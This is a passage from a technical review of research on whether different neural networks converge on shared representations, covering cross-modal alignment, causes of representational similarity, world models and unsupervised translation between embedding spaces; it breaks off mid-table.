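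Suppose that two encoders each produce $d$ uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $C_f$ be the covariance of the part of encoder $f$'s output that the scene explains, and define $\rho(f) = \mathrm{tr}(C_f^{1/2})/d$. This is 1 if the output depends only on the scene and 0 if the scene explains none of it. For an image $x_1$ and a caption $x_2$ of the same scene, with independent nuisances, even the best rotation $Q$ leaves an average squared distance of

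$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Qf_1(x_1) - f_2(x_2)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 2d\,\big(1 - \min(\rho(f_1), \rho(f_2))\big)$$

If the scene explains half the variance of every coordinate of the text encoder, then $\rho = \sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$, and the distance can't fall below $0.59d$, compared with $2d$ for two unrelated encoders. Averaging five captions with independent nuisances raises the scene's share of the variance to five sixths. After rescaling, $\rho$ is 0.91 and the bound falls to $0.17d$, if the image encoder's $\rho$ is at least as high. If it is lower, the image encoder's $\rho$ determines the bound, and adding more captions doesn't lower it further.

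The theorem covers variation in how people describe a scene, but averaging can't restore information missing from every caption. Averaging also removes real differences between images. Five generated pictures of "a dog on a beach" may show different breeds, and their average mostly keeps what they have in common, which is close to what the prompt specified. The higher score in that test is therefore weak evidence that the models represent individual pictures similarly.

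He and colleagues have other evidence of finer agreement. In Pick-a-Pic, people choose between two generated images for the same prompt. The preferred images aligned better with the prompts than the rejected ones, for predictions in either direction. COCO captions also aligned better with their photographs when CLIP rated them a closer match. But each score describes a whole set of images or captions, so these results don't show that the models could pick out the preferred image in a particular pair.

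### Frames and captions in video

*Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied 121 vision and language models and varied the amount of both visual and text input. The main test used 1,024 clips from VATEX, a collection of videos about ten seconds long, each with ten captions by different people. As in the 2024 experiment, the researchers computed the neighbour score with $k=10$ and kept the highest-scoring pair of layers.

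The researchers joined a clip's captions into a single text and averaged the language model's vectors over all its word pieces. For image models, they averaged the vectors of separate frames. Video models process several frames together, so they averaged over longer segments when a video had more frames than the model could take at once. Each clip remained one item, so extra captions and frames did not add related items to the gallery.

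With a single frame and a single caption, the best image model scored about 0.21, with Gemma 2 as the language model. Averaging over frames raised the best image-model score to about 0.22. Extra captions had a larger effect. Across models, the score with ten captions was about 1.6 times the score with one, minus 0.018. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a 60% improvement, but a model that starts at 0.20 gains only about 51% because of the subtraction.

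They also fitted a formula to the scores for $n_f$ frames and $n_c$ captions:

$$\text{score} = S_\infty - \left(C_f\, n_f^{-\alpha} + C_c\, n_c^{-\beta}\right)$$

$S_\infty$ is the score that the formula approaches as both numbers grow. It is 0.37 for DINOv2 and 0.41 for VideoMAEv2, a self-supervised video model. The fitted values of the other constants give these predictions:

| Frames | Captions | DINOv2 | VideoMAEv2 |
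|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

DINOv2 agrees more with the language model than VideoMAEv2 does when there is one frame, but less when there are 16. A ranking of vision models by agreement with text can therefore change with the number of frames, even if the clips and captions stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues offer these results as a partial answer to Huh and colleagues' question about the score of 0.16. They argue that the score is low largely because the models receive poor data at test time. Better data roughly doubles the score in some cases. However, the fitted maximum of about 0.4 is still far from 1, and it is extrapolated from at most ten captions. It also comes from a gallery of about a thousand items, where high scores are easier to reach than in a large one.

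Extra captions can help even when they add no information. In another test, a Gemini model split one detailed video caption into ten short ones, with instructions to add nothing new. As few as three of the short captions gave a higher score than the original, and the gains levelled off at around six for most models. If Gemini followed its instructions, the score rose without any increase in shared information, which is a problem for the idea that mutual information alone determines alignment. In the published example, all ten captions mention the burger that someone is making, so repetition may give the main subject more weight in the averaged vector.

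### Controlling how much the inputs share

Replacing one caption with another can change length, wording and information all at once. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues, 2025) used artificial data to control the information directly. Each item consisted of random zeros and ones, divided into a shared part $x_r$ and two unique parts, $x_{u_1}$ and $x_{u_2}$. One network received $[x_r, x_{u_1}]$, and the other received a scrambled version of $[x_r, x_{u_2}]$ that kept all its information. Both networks learned to predict a label that depended on eight features, and the researchers varied how many of these were unique to one input, from zero to eight.

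The highest CKA between any two networks fell as the number of unique features rose. When the label depended mostly on shared features, deeper networks could undo more of the scrambling and align better. When it depended mostly on unique features, deeper networks still performed better on the task but were not reliably more aligned. With more than three unique features, better-performing networks were less aligned in some runs.

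This experiment supports the idea that there is a limit larger models can't overcome. But it doesn't fully separate the effects of the inputs and of training, because changing which features determine the label also changes what each network has to learn.

In a second experiment, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues kept the trained models fixed, but deleted a percentage of the characters in each WIT caption and replaced a percentage of the pixels in each image with random noise. The highest alignment between DINOv2 and the language models fell as the damage increased. At 5% damage, better language models aligned more closely with DINOv2, as in the 2024 results, but at 25% this relationship had disappeared. Damaged text is unlike most of a language model's training data, so the language models may have produced poor vectors for reasons other than the missing information.

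They found a similar contrast in existing datasets. For images of digits paired with recordings of the same digits, alignment correlated with accuracy at 0.94 for the image models and 0.97 for the audio models. For MOSEI, where the task is to recognise emotions and sentiment from a speaker's face, voice and words, all six correlations were negative, between −0.15 and −0.37. A face and a transcript can each contain clues that the other lacks, so a good model of one is less likely to resemble a good model of the other.

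### What a low score can mean

A low cross-modal score can mean that two models represent the same information differently, or that their inputs contain different information. Word order is a fairly clear case of the first. Zhu and colleagues paired videos with captions such as "A red circle appears after a blue circle". The language models placed this caption closest to the one with the colours swapped, which describes the opposite order, and farther from "A blue circle appears before a red circle", which means the same thing. The text contains the order of events, but the vectors from the layers used barely reflect it.

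The ten human captions for each VATEX clip could be used to test whether differences in what people choose to mention explain the gap between video and text. A researcher could give a language model five of each clip's captions, separately give it the other five, and compute the neighbour score between the two arrangements. Because the model and layer would be the same, any score below 1 would have to come from the captions. If the score were close to 0.4, differences in what people mention could explain much of the gap. A score near 1 would rule out that explanation, but the gap could still come from details that every caption omits, such as the exact camera angle.

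Without such an estimate, it is hard to test the version of the hypothesis in which shared information limits alignment, because any low score could be the highest the inputs allow. Results with richer captions and more frames show that many published scores were below this limit, but not how far below.

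## Shared training data, tasks and architecture as causes of agreement

Two language models trained on the same web pages could agree closely about which sentences are alike even if most of those pages were false. Two networks with the same architecture could agree because that architecture processes similar inputs in similar ways. Researchers can't identify the cause from a similarity score alone, and large published models tend to share their data sources, their architecture and the world they describe. To find the cause, researchers have to vary the training data or the architecture, or study untrained networks.

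### Varying the overlap between training sets

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and controlled how much their training data and classes overlapped. In the "dataset splitting" design, both networks learn the same classes and share a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples in each class. In "task splitting", each network learns $K$ classes, and the two have $\alpha K$ classes in common. Networks that share a class also share its examples, so task splitting increases data overlap along with task overlap.

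To vary the task alone, they built ColorShapeDigit800K, a collection of images that each contain a shape and a digit in some colour. Both networks train on exactly the same images, and only the labels change:

| Labels for one network | Labels for the other | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 |
| Shape and digit | Shape and colour | 80 and 80 |
| Shape and digit | Digit and colour | 80 and 100 |
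| Shape and colour | Digit and colour | 80 and 100 |
| All three | All three | 800 and 800 |

The other experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, an image autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them), and small GPT-style language models trained on collections such as Shakespeare and TinyStories. Each image setting had ten pairs of networks and each language setting had six, with different random seeds. Li and colleagues cited the finding that similarities don't transfer uniformly between datasets, so they computed CKA both on test images from the training collection and on unfamiliar images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN). For the language models, the unfamiliar text included Wikipedia articles.

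CKA rose with both kinds of overlap in nearly all of these settings. The mutual information between the amount of overlap and CKA was highest when data and tasks overlapped together. Mutual information measures how well overlap predicts CKA, not how much CKA rises, so it could be higher for a rise from 0.80 to 0.82 with no scatter between seeds than for a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 with a lot of scatter.

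The colour-and-shape experiment also has a confound, because the number of classes grows from about ten to 800 as the tasks overlap more. A network that separates 800 classes must encode shape, digit and colour, so two such networks may agree because each encodes everything in the picture. Training both networks on shape and digit would give complete overlap with only 80 classes, and comparing that pair with the mixed 80-class pairs would isolate the effect of overlap.

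The 2026 conference version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, adds larger language models and image generators and makes a more cautious claim. It describes overlap as "positively associated" with similarity in many settings, with clear evidence for classifiers and weaker trends for language generation. This somewhat weakens the case that large language models agree because they share web data, since those models generate text. The paper also reports that adversarial images, which are altered to fool one vision model, fool another more often when the two models are more similar.

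These experiments show that shared training data can raise similarity, but not that agreement depends on it. Even at zero overlap, both training sets are samples of CIFAR-10, so the same people made them in the same way. The score at $\alpha = 0$ is as informative as the slope, because it shows how much the networks agree when they share no training images. In the first version, both networks in a pair also have the same architecture.

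Models that share training data, tasks and architecture can still form different representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small digit classifiers that went through the same training stages in different orders. With rotated digits, the two orders led to nearly the same average accuracy, 98.73% and 98.69%, but the hidden representations differed. Longer training didn't remove the difference. In the main experiment, the measure of representational difference averaged 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000, although only five pairs were trained for 50,000 updates.

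### Agreement on problems that language models fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), Usama and Chang argue that much of the agreement between language models comes from their design. They ran 16 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (common sense). The main analysis compares the 14 smaller models in 91 pairs. For each problem, they took each model's representation at the last input token, before it generated an answer.

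A problem counts as hard if at most four of the 14 models answered it correctly (201 problems), medium if five to nine did (375), and easy if ten or more did (224), so difficulty is relative to these models. Mean CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters left the gap about the same.

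Usama and Chang consider this the reverse of what the Platonic hypothesis predicts, since models should agree most where they represent reality successfully. But the hypothesis is that better models agree more with each other, which doesn't directly imply that a given set of models agrees more on the questions it gets right. A model can represent a question about chemistry well and still not know the answer.

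The gap also depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | −0.122 |

These four gaps average 0.02, while the gap for all the problems together is 0.067. The difference may come from the mix of problems. Benchmarks differ in format and topic, so any two models will probably separate mathematics problems from common-sense ones, and that separation alone can raise CKA. If the hard group contains a more varied mix of benchmarks than the easy group, its CKA will be higher for that reason. Giving both groups the same number of problems from each benchmark would remove this effect.

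Usama and Chang propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. They found that attention was more diffuse on hard problems, and suggest that diffuse attention averages over the text in much the same way in every model. They describe this evidence as correlational. Attention can also spread over more positions in a longer text, so hard problems might have more diffuse attention only because they are longer.

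They also divided each model's layers at the point where a linear classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. If that result holds up, language models represent the input in mostly similar ways but process it in much less similar ways. But the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

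### Whether untrained networks really agree more

The most striking result in *Convergence Without Understanding* is that untrained versions of the 14 models were more alike than the trained ones:

| Score | Untrained pairs | Trained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, and that the similarity remaining after training comes from shared architecture and data statistics.

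Their CKA has no correction for the width of the layers or the number of problems. They mention this weakness and say that centring the activations and checking the neighbour overlap reduce it. Centring is already part of CKA, so it doesn't help here. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors with $d$ independent coordinates, linear CKA is about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 800 problems and 4,096 coordinates, a common width for models of this size, the chance score is 0.84, close to the untrained score. With only the 201 hard problems, it is 0.95. Real activations vary mainly along a few directions, which lowers their chance score. Training usually changes how many directions matter, so the trained and untrained models may have quite different chance scores. The gap between 0.864 and 0.612 therefore can't be treated directly as a difference in similarity. Recomputing CKA with one model's problems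 in shuffled order would show how much the chance scores differ.

The neighbour overlap is stronger evidence of similarity. With five neighbours per problem and 800 problems, unrelated models would share less than 1% of neighbours, so an overlap of 0.592 shows that the untrained models arrange the problems alike. This is probably because problems that share many words tend to get similar vectors even with random weights, as similar images did in Cui and colleagues' random networks.

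The overall trained score of 0.612 is also hard to reconcile with the scores on the difficulty groups, where trained models scored between 0.830 and 0.897. The untrained score of 0.864 lies inside that range. The paper doesn't explain why the overall trained score is so much lower. A larger set of problems lowers uncorrected CKA somewhat, and the two analyses may average over different layers. Without scores computed from the same layers and problems, it isn't clear that training lowers CKA at all.

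Even if it does, the conclusion about a residue doesn't follow, because untrained networks might share one arrangement and trained networks a different one. Let the centred kernel matrices of two untrained networks both equal $A$, and let those of two trained networks equal $B + E_1$ and $B + E_2$, where $A$, $B$, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are mutually orthogonal and $E_1$ and $E_2$ have the same norm. If $\lVert B \rVert^2$ is 1.5 times $\lVert E_1 \rVert^2$, CKA is 1 for the untrained pair and $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$ for the trained pair. But CKA between a trained and an untrained network is 0, so everything the trained pair shares came from training. Comparing each trained network with an untrained one would show whether they have an arrangement in common.

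Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They reduced each model's table of similarities to 50 dimensions, matched the dimensions across models, and scored each by how consistently it recurred, after correcting for chance. The highest score was 0.54, compared with a median of 0.84 for repeated analyses of a single model. Dimensions from untrained networks and raw pixels scored near zero, so what the trained models have in common is largely absent before training.

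### How much architecture matters

A shared design could still influence what networks learn during training. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares three language models that process text from left to right with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which processes the whole text at once. CKA was higher among the three than between any of them and FLAN-T5, regardless of which organisation had trained them. The neighbour score didn't separate the two groups. Because FLAN-T5 was the only encoder in the comparison, the difference in CKA could come from any of its peculiarities, including its training objective.

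Comparisons of larger collections of vision models give less support to architecture as a cause of agreement. Mahner and colleagues found that differences in architecture, objective, training data, size and performance did not explain which dimensions recur across models. People who looked at the images associated with each dimension judged 78% of the least shared dimensions to have no clear meaning, but only 4% of the most shared. Most of the widely shared dimensions involved recognisable concepts such as animals or food. The hypothesis would predict this, but photographers' shared habits could also produce it.

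*Dogs aren't Cars* attributes some of the agreement between models to low capacity. Among the vision models it compared, the most similar under CKA were those with the lowest capacity, rather than those from the architecture family that recent work had favoured. The paper proposes that a small network can represent little beyond the distinctions every competent classifier needs. The measured agreement also depends on the probe dataset. On images from many categories, CKA mostly reflects those basic distinctions, while a set containing only dog breeds reveals disagreement within the category.

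### Predicting the consequences of actions

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action, so that a robot or game-playing program can plan ahead. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to make such predictions makes networks converge. In each of their models, a fixed vision encoder turns video frames into vectors, and a six-layer transformer called the predictor learns to predict the next frame's vectors from earlier frames and actions. They varied the encoder, using four sizes of DINOv2, the image-text model SigLIP, a masked autoencoder (MAE) and a ResNet-18. The simulated tasks were steering through a maze, getting past a wall, pushing a block, and handling rope and loose particles.

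They chose the model with the smallest DINOv2 encoder, which planned well on average, as a reference, and measured how many neighbours its predictor shared with the other models' predictors during training. The probe items were situations from simulated runs that the predictors had not trained on. In most tasks, the overlap clearly rose over ten passes through the training data for SigLIP and the masked autoencoder. It was high from the start for the larger DINOv2 encoders and stayed low for ResNet-18. Using SigLIP or the masked autoencoder as the reference gave much the same pattern, but with longer training the overlap sometimes fell or levelled off.

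To check whether the predictors had simply inherited their similarity from their encoders, Li, Ma and colleagues also measured the overlap between the encoders. After one training pass, the predictors usually overlapped less than the encoders did, but their overlap often rose by the tenth pass. Over the same period, the predictors generally didn't become more like their own encoders. This is decent evidence that training on a common prediction task can create new agreement.

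They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trained adapters in between, and measured how often the hybrid reached its goal:

| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in the maze | Success at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
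| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the failures in the last two rows to the masked autoencoder's weaker planning at the wall. That can't be the whole explanation, because the complete MAE model succeeded 56% of the time there with the same early layers. Those layers evidently contain useful information that the adapters couldn't translate for the other models.

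ResNet-18 seems to differ from the other encoders because of its architecture, and its weaker planning doesn't fully explain the difference. It planned much worse than the others at pushing the block, but in the maze its success rate of 0.76 was slightly above that of the three larger DINOv2 models. However, ResNet-18 is only one small convolutional encoder, so the result may not hold for convolutional networks in general.

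All the predictors had the same design, objective and simulated environment, so the experiment shows convergence when nearly everything except the encoder is shared. It also doesn't isolate the role of actions, since predictors trained on the same videos without the actions might converge just as much.

### Separating the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions:

| Cause of agreement | Separate data from the same world | Different architectures, same data | Different worlds, same architecture |
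|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training items | Agreement falls | Agreement stays | Agreement falls |
| Shared architecture | Agreement stays | Agreement falls | Agreement stays |
| Structure of the world | Agreement stays | Agreement stays | Agreement falls |

The most direct test of the Platonic explanation would train networks of different designs on separate data from the same world. If they still agreed well beyond chance and beyond the agreement between untrained networks, neither shared training examples nor shared design could explain the agreement. Independent groups would also have to collect the datasets, or the networks could agree because the same people chose what to record.

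*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) says that completely independent training data is unattainable for large models, and leaves open how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure. It offers comparisons between vision and language models as one piece of evidence that shared training data isn't the whole explanation, since photographs and sentences overlap very little as training items. The agreement between DINOv2 and language models is therefore better evidence for a common source in the world than the much higher scores between two language models. But this agreement is small, and the people who put photographs on the web also write the text around them, so the two kinds of data aren't fully independent.

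Li, Vu and colleagues come closest to using separate data. In their zero-overlap condition, the models share no training images, but they have the same architecture and their images come from the same original collection. The world-model study comes closest to training models on a known common world. Researchers could use its simulators to add the missing conditions with modest effort. They could train each predictor on separately generated runs, replace some of the transformers with other designs, and change the physics for one group, for example by making the rope stiff. They could then compare all the predictors on the same probe situations.

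## Translating between embedding spaces without paired examples

To compute a similarity score, an experimenter has to know which items correspond. If two models arrange their embeddings of those items similarly, the experimenter should also be able to infer the correspondence from the arrangements alone, as a geographer could name the cities on an unlabelled map from the distances between them.

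Suppose a vision model places cats and dogs 2 apart, dogs and aeroplanes 6 apart, and cats and aeroplanes 7 apart. A language model has vectors for the same three words, but they are labelled only P, Q and R. The distances are 4 from P to Q, 7 from Q to R and 9 from P to R. Matching cat with P, dog with Q and aeroplane with R gives squared differences of 4, 1 and 4, a total of 9. Swapping cat and dog gives 13, and the other four matchings give at least 33. The best fit would identify all three words even though no distance is the same in both models. But if all three distances were equal within each model, every matching would fit equally well, so blind matching needs a distinctive arrangement.

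### How vec2vec learns a translation

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to text encoders, which turn a passage into one vector, called an embedding. The paper proposes a "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that networks with the same objective and modality, but different data and architectures, converge so closely that a program can learn to translate between their embeddings without paired examples. This version covers fewer networks than the 2024 hypothesis but makes a stronger claim about them.

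Their method, vec2vec, passes every vector through a shared latent space. Each encoder has an input adapter $A_i$ that leads into this space and an output adapter $B_i$ that leads out of it, with a common network $T$ in between. The translations between encoders 1 and 2 are

$$F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1, \qquad F_2 = B_1 \circ T \circ A_2$$

The training text comes from Natural Questions, a collection of user queries with answers from Wikipedia. Each of the two encoders gets a million 64-token passages, and no passage appears in both sets.

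An adversarial loss makes the translated vectors resemble the target encoder's own. Networks called discriminators learn to tell the two apart, while the translator learns to make this harder. Other discriminators do the same in the latent space. This gives the translated vectors the right overall distribution, but it doesn't ensure that each passage gets the right vector. If passages about football and cooking were equally common and equally spread out, a translator could swap the two topics and the discriminators couldn't detect it.

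The cycle-consistency loss penalises a translator if a vector changes on a trip to the other space and back:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CC} = \mathbb{E}\lVert F_2(F_1(x)) - x\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert F_1(F_2(y)) - y\rVert^2$$

The cycle loss doesn't prevent the translator from swapping football and cooking either, because the return trip can undo the swap. The reconstruction loss similarly requires a vector to stay close to the original after being mapped into the latent space and back. The remaining loss, vector space preservation, penalizes changes in the inner products between passages under translation. Football can then take the place of cooking only if it has much the same relations to every other topic. For translation from the encoder GTE to the encoder GTR, removing any one of this loss, the cycle loss or the latent discriminators cut the matching accuracy from 91% to about zero.

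### Matching accuracy for each pair of encoders

To test a translator, Jha and colleagues ran new passages from Natural Questions through both encoders. They translated each vector and looked for the nearest of the target encoder's vectors for 8,192 passages. Matching accuracy is the share of translations whose nearest vector belongs to the same passage, so random guessing would give about 0.01%. The table shows this accuracy, with the average cosine similarity between the translation and the correct vector in brackets:

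| From | To Granite | To GTR | To GTE | To Stella | To E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | – | 99% (0.80) | 95% (0.87) | 98% (0.79) | 98% (0.85) |
| GTR | 99% (0.81) | – | 93% (0.87) | 99% (0.80) | 84% (0.83) |
| GTE | 95% (0.75) | 91% (0.75) | – | 100% (0.89) | 99% (0.87) |
| Stella | 98% (0.80) | 100% (0.82) | 100% (0.92) | – | 100% (0.86) |
| E5 | 99% (0.81) | 82% (0.74) | 100% (0.90) | 100% (0.78) | – |

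GTE, Stella and E5 are all built on the language model BERT. Their raw vectors match 99% to 100% of passages without translation, presumably because of this common origin. The six translation directions between these models are therefore poor evidence of independent convergence. The other 14 directions are much better evidence, because the raw vectors match almost no passages and vec2vec matches 82% to 100%.

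Cosine similarity is a less reliable guide than accuracy. When translating from GTR to E5, vec2vec has an average cosine of 0.83 and an accuracy of 84%. Optimal transport, an older method that maps one set of vectors onto the other with the least total movement, has the same average cosine but an accuracy of about zero. E5's vectors probably all point in similar directions, so even a vector near their average is close to most of them.

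The method also worked between GTE and Qwen, an encoder about 37 times larger. Accuracy was 92% in one direction and 88% in the other, though with only 1,024 candidates.

### Tweets, medical records and CLIP

Jha and colleagues then used the same translators, without retraining, on tweets and hospital records. These are the results for the 14 directions between encoders that don't share BERT:

| Test text | Candidates | Average accuracy | Range |
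|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 95% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 92% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 21% | 1–60% |

Medical records may be harder to tell apart than Wikipedia passages because they resemble each other more, but this can't be the whole explanation. For GTE and E5, matching the raw vectors directly pairs 98% of the records correctly, but after translation only 54% are matched in one direction and 60% in the other. The two encoders represent these records similarly, and translation loses some of that similarity. The learned map is therefore partly specific to the kind of text it was trained on. The paper's description of the translations as "domain-agnostic" fits the tweets much better than the records.

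The translated vectors still carry some meaning. For the same 14 directions, the ten disease labels nearest to a translated record included a correct one for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% when a single encoder produced both the records and the labels. Jha and colleagues take the fact that rare medical concepts survive translation as evidence of a universal representation, which seems too strong for results this far below the single-encoder figure. Translation poses a privacy risk whether or not that interpretation is right. For some pairs of encoders, they recovered some information about as many as 80% of corporate emails from the translated vectors, as judged by a language model.

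Results were weaker with CLIP's text encoder. Accuracy was 0% to 35% when translating into CLIP's space and 0% to 72% when translating out of it. Translation between CLIP and either GTE or E5 almost completely failed in both directions. The strong hypothesis doesn't cover this case, since CLIP has a different training objective.

A translator from Granite to CLIP could also match captions to images. It put the correct photograph among the top 16 of 5,000 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own text encoder and 0.3% by chance. But CLIP learned the link between text and images from paired examples, so this result doesn't show that vision and language can be translated without pairs.

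### Failed runs and a simpler method

Adversarial training is unstable, and Jha and colleagues chose the best of several runs for their main results. In a separate test, they trained 15 translators from different random starting weights for each of two encoder pairs. Within ten passes through the data, 14 of the 15 translators reached 80% accuracy for the pair that shared a backbone, compared with three of 15 for the pair that didn't.

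The failed runs are weak evidence against a common structure, because a translator couldn't match 95% of 8,192 passages by luck. They matter more for the claim that the method works without pairs. If the researchers chose the best run by its matching accuracy, they needed pairs to choose it.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces adversarial training with a simpler procedure. It groups each encoder's vectors into clusters and matches clusters across encoders by comparing the similarities between cluster centres within each space. It then fits a nearly orthogonal linear map to these approximate pairs and improves the map by repeatedly matching nearest neighbours. Dar reports that the method equals or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 vectors instead of two million, and is far more stable. If so, the map between these encoders' spaces is close to a rotation, and vec2vec's failed runs were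 mostly due to problems in training.

Both methods depend on the choice of text. The two sets of passages don't overlap, but they come from the same collection, so a cluster in one set usually has a counterpart in the other. If one encoder's sample contained only court rulings and the other's only recipes, the clusters would have no counterparts. The shared distribution of topics provides some of the information that pairs would.

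### Matching photographs to class names

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried blind matching between vision and language. They averaged a vision model's vectors over all the images in a class and a language model's vectors over several prompts naming it. They then looked for the matching $\pi$ of images to names that minimises

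$$\sum_{i,j}\left(\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert - \lVert \mathbf{y}_{\pi(i)}-\mathbf{y}_{\pi(j)}\rVert\right)^2$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ are the average image and text vectors of class $i$. This is the calculation in the example with cats, dogs and aeroplanes. With ten classes there are 3.6 million possible matchings, few enough to find the best one with certainty.

Most of the 32 vision models scored above the 10% accuracy expected by chance. DINOv2 had the highest average accuracy and reached 100% on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its photographs from ImageNet.

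Accuracy depended on the photographs even when the models and classes stayed the same. With DINOv2 and one language model, average accuracy was 79% on CINIC-10, with a standard deviation of 3 points over random subsets of the images. On CIFAR-10 it was 70%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. Different matchings can therefore fit the distances between class averages almost equally well, so a different sample of photographs can change which one fits best.

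For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues took classes from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. They used the correct pairs to search for the subsets of classes on which the vision and language models agreed best, then matched the classes in those subsets without using the pairs. Accuracy was high for many of these subsets with fewer than 40 classes, and fell as the subsets grew. This shows that some sets of classes are arranged similarly in both models' embedding spaces, but it is weak evidence about an arbitrary set.

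They also tried to classify photographs without labels, by sorting CIFAR-10 images into clusters and matching each cluster to a class name. The best combination of models classified 51% of the images correctly, well above the 10% that random guessing would achieve but far below the accuracy of an ordinary classifier.

Some of the structure that blind matching uses may come directly from the pixels. On captioned photographs, the neighbour score between images and text fell steadily as Schnaus and colleagues shuffled more of the pairs, even with an untrained vision model or raw pixel values. Pixels and words can therefore share some similarity structure before a vision model learns anything, though trained models scored higher. Matching classes from raw pixels would show how much of the blind-matching accuracy this explains.

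### One rotation for images and text

Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, used pairs for images but not for text. They compared an OpenAI CLIP model with a version trained on LAION images, and a larger CLIP model with two other image-text models, SigLIP and FLAVA. They ran the same images through both models and found the orthogonal map that best carried one set of vectors onto the other:

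$$\hat{Q} = \arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I} \sum_i \lVert \tilde f(x_i) - Q f(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ and $\tilde f$ are the two image encoders, with each model's average vector subtracted. On photographs of pet breeds, the map raised the average cosine similarity between the models' image vectors from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same map also brought the two models' text vectors much closer together. The text result is notable because these models place images and texts in separate regions of the space, and a map fitted in one region could behave arbitrarily in the other.

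A short derivation explains why it can work. Suppose that the inner product between any image and any text is the same in both models, and that the image vectors are related by an invertible matrix, $\tilde f(x) = A f(x)$. With $g$ and $\tilde g$ as the text encoders,

$$f(x)^{\top} g(y) = \tilde f(x)^{\top}\tilde g(y) = f(x)^{\top}A^{\top}\tilde g(y)$$

If this holds for enough different images, then $\tilde g(y) = (A^{\top})^{-1} g(y)$. Because all the vectors have length 1, $A$ must also be orthogonal if the images are varied enough. For an orthogonal matrix $(A^{\top})^{-1} = A$, so $A$ maps the text embeddings as well as the image embeddings.

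The first supposition requires two models with different training data to learn the same inner products. Gupta and colleagues prove that ideal contrastive models would learn the same inner products, up to a constant, if both datasets were made by filtering images and texts independently from a common source. Removing blurred photographs and offensive captions could meet this condition. Filtering would break it if photographs of horses tended to be kept only when their captions mentioned the police, because this changes which images and texts go together.

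Fitting the map on images from 10 to 15 breeds was enough for it to work on the other breeds, and a map fitted on pets also worked on Caltech-101, which contains many kinds of object. More flexible linear and nonlinear maps fitted the images better but transferred poorly to text. For linear maps, the derivation suggests one reason. Unless $A$ is orthogonal, the correct map for text is $(A^{\top})^{-1}$, so applying $A$ itself would fail even if it mapped the images perfectly.

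These models all learned from images and captions with similar objectives, so their agreement is less surprising than agreement between separate vision and language models would be. The tests also mostly measured whether a vector was closest to the right class, and Gupta and colleagues don't claim gains for finer retrieval.

### When alignment has to be learned

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (Yoon, Yue and Kim, 2025) tested whether separate vision and language models agree on details. Each image had a correct caption and a slightly altered one, such as "a brown dog chasing a blue ball" when the ball is red. CKA and three other similarity scores were nearly the same for the altered captions as for the correct ones, but fell for unrelated captions.

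Their method, JAM, leaves both models unchanged and trains a small autoencoder on top of each. The autoencoders compress the two kinds of vector into a common space, using correct image-caption pairs, and also learn to reconstruct the original vectors. In the version that worked best, training also pushes altered captions away from the image. These are the accuracies for choosing between the correct and the altered caption, where guessing would give 50%:

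| Model and training | Replaced detail | Added detail | Swapped details |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAM, correct pairs only | 65% | 58% | 57% |
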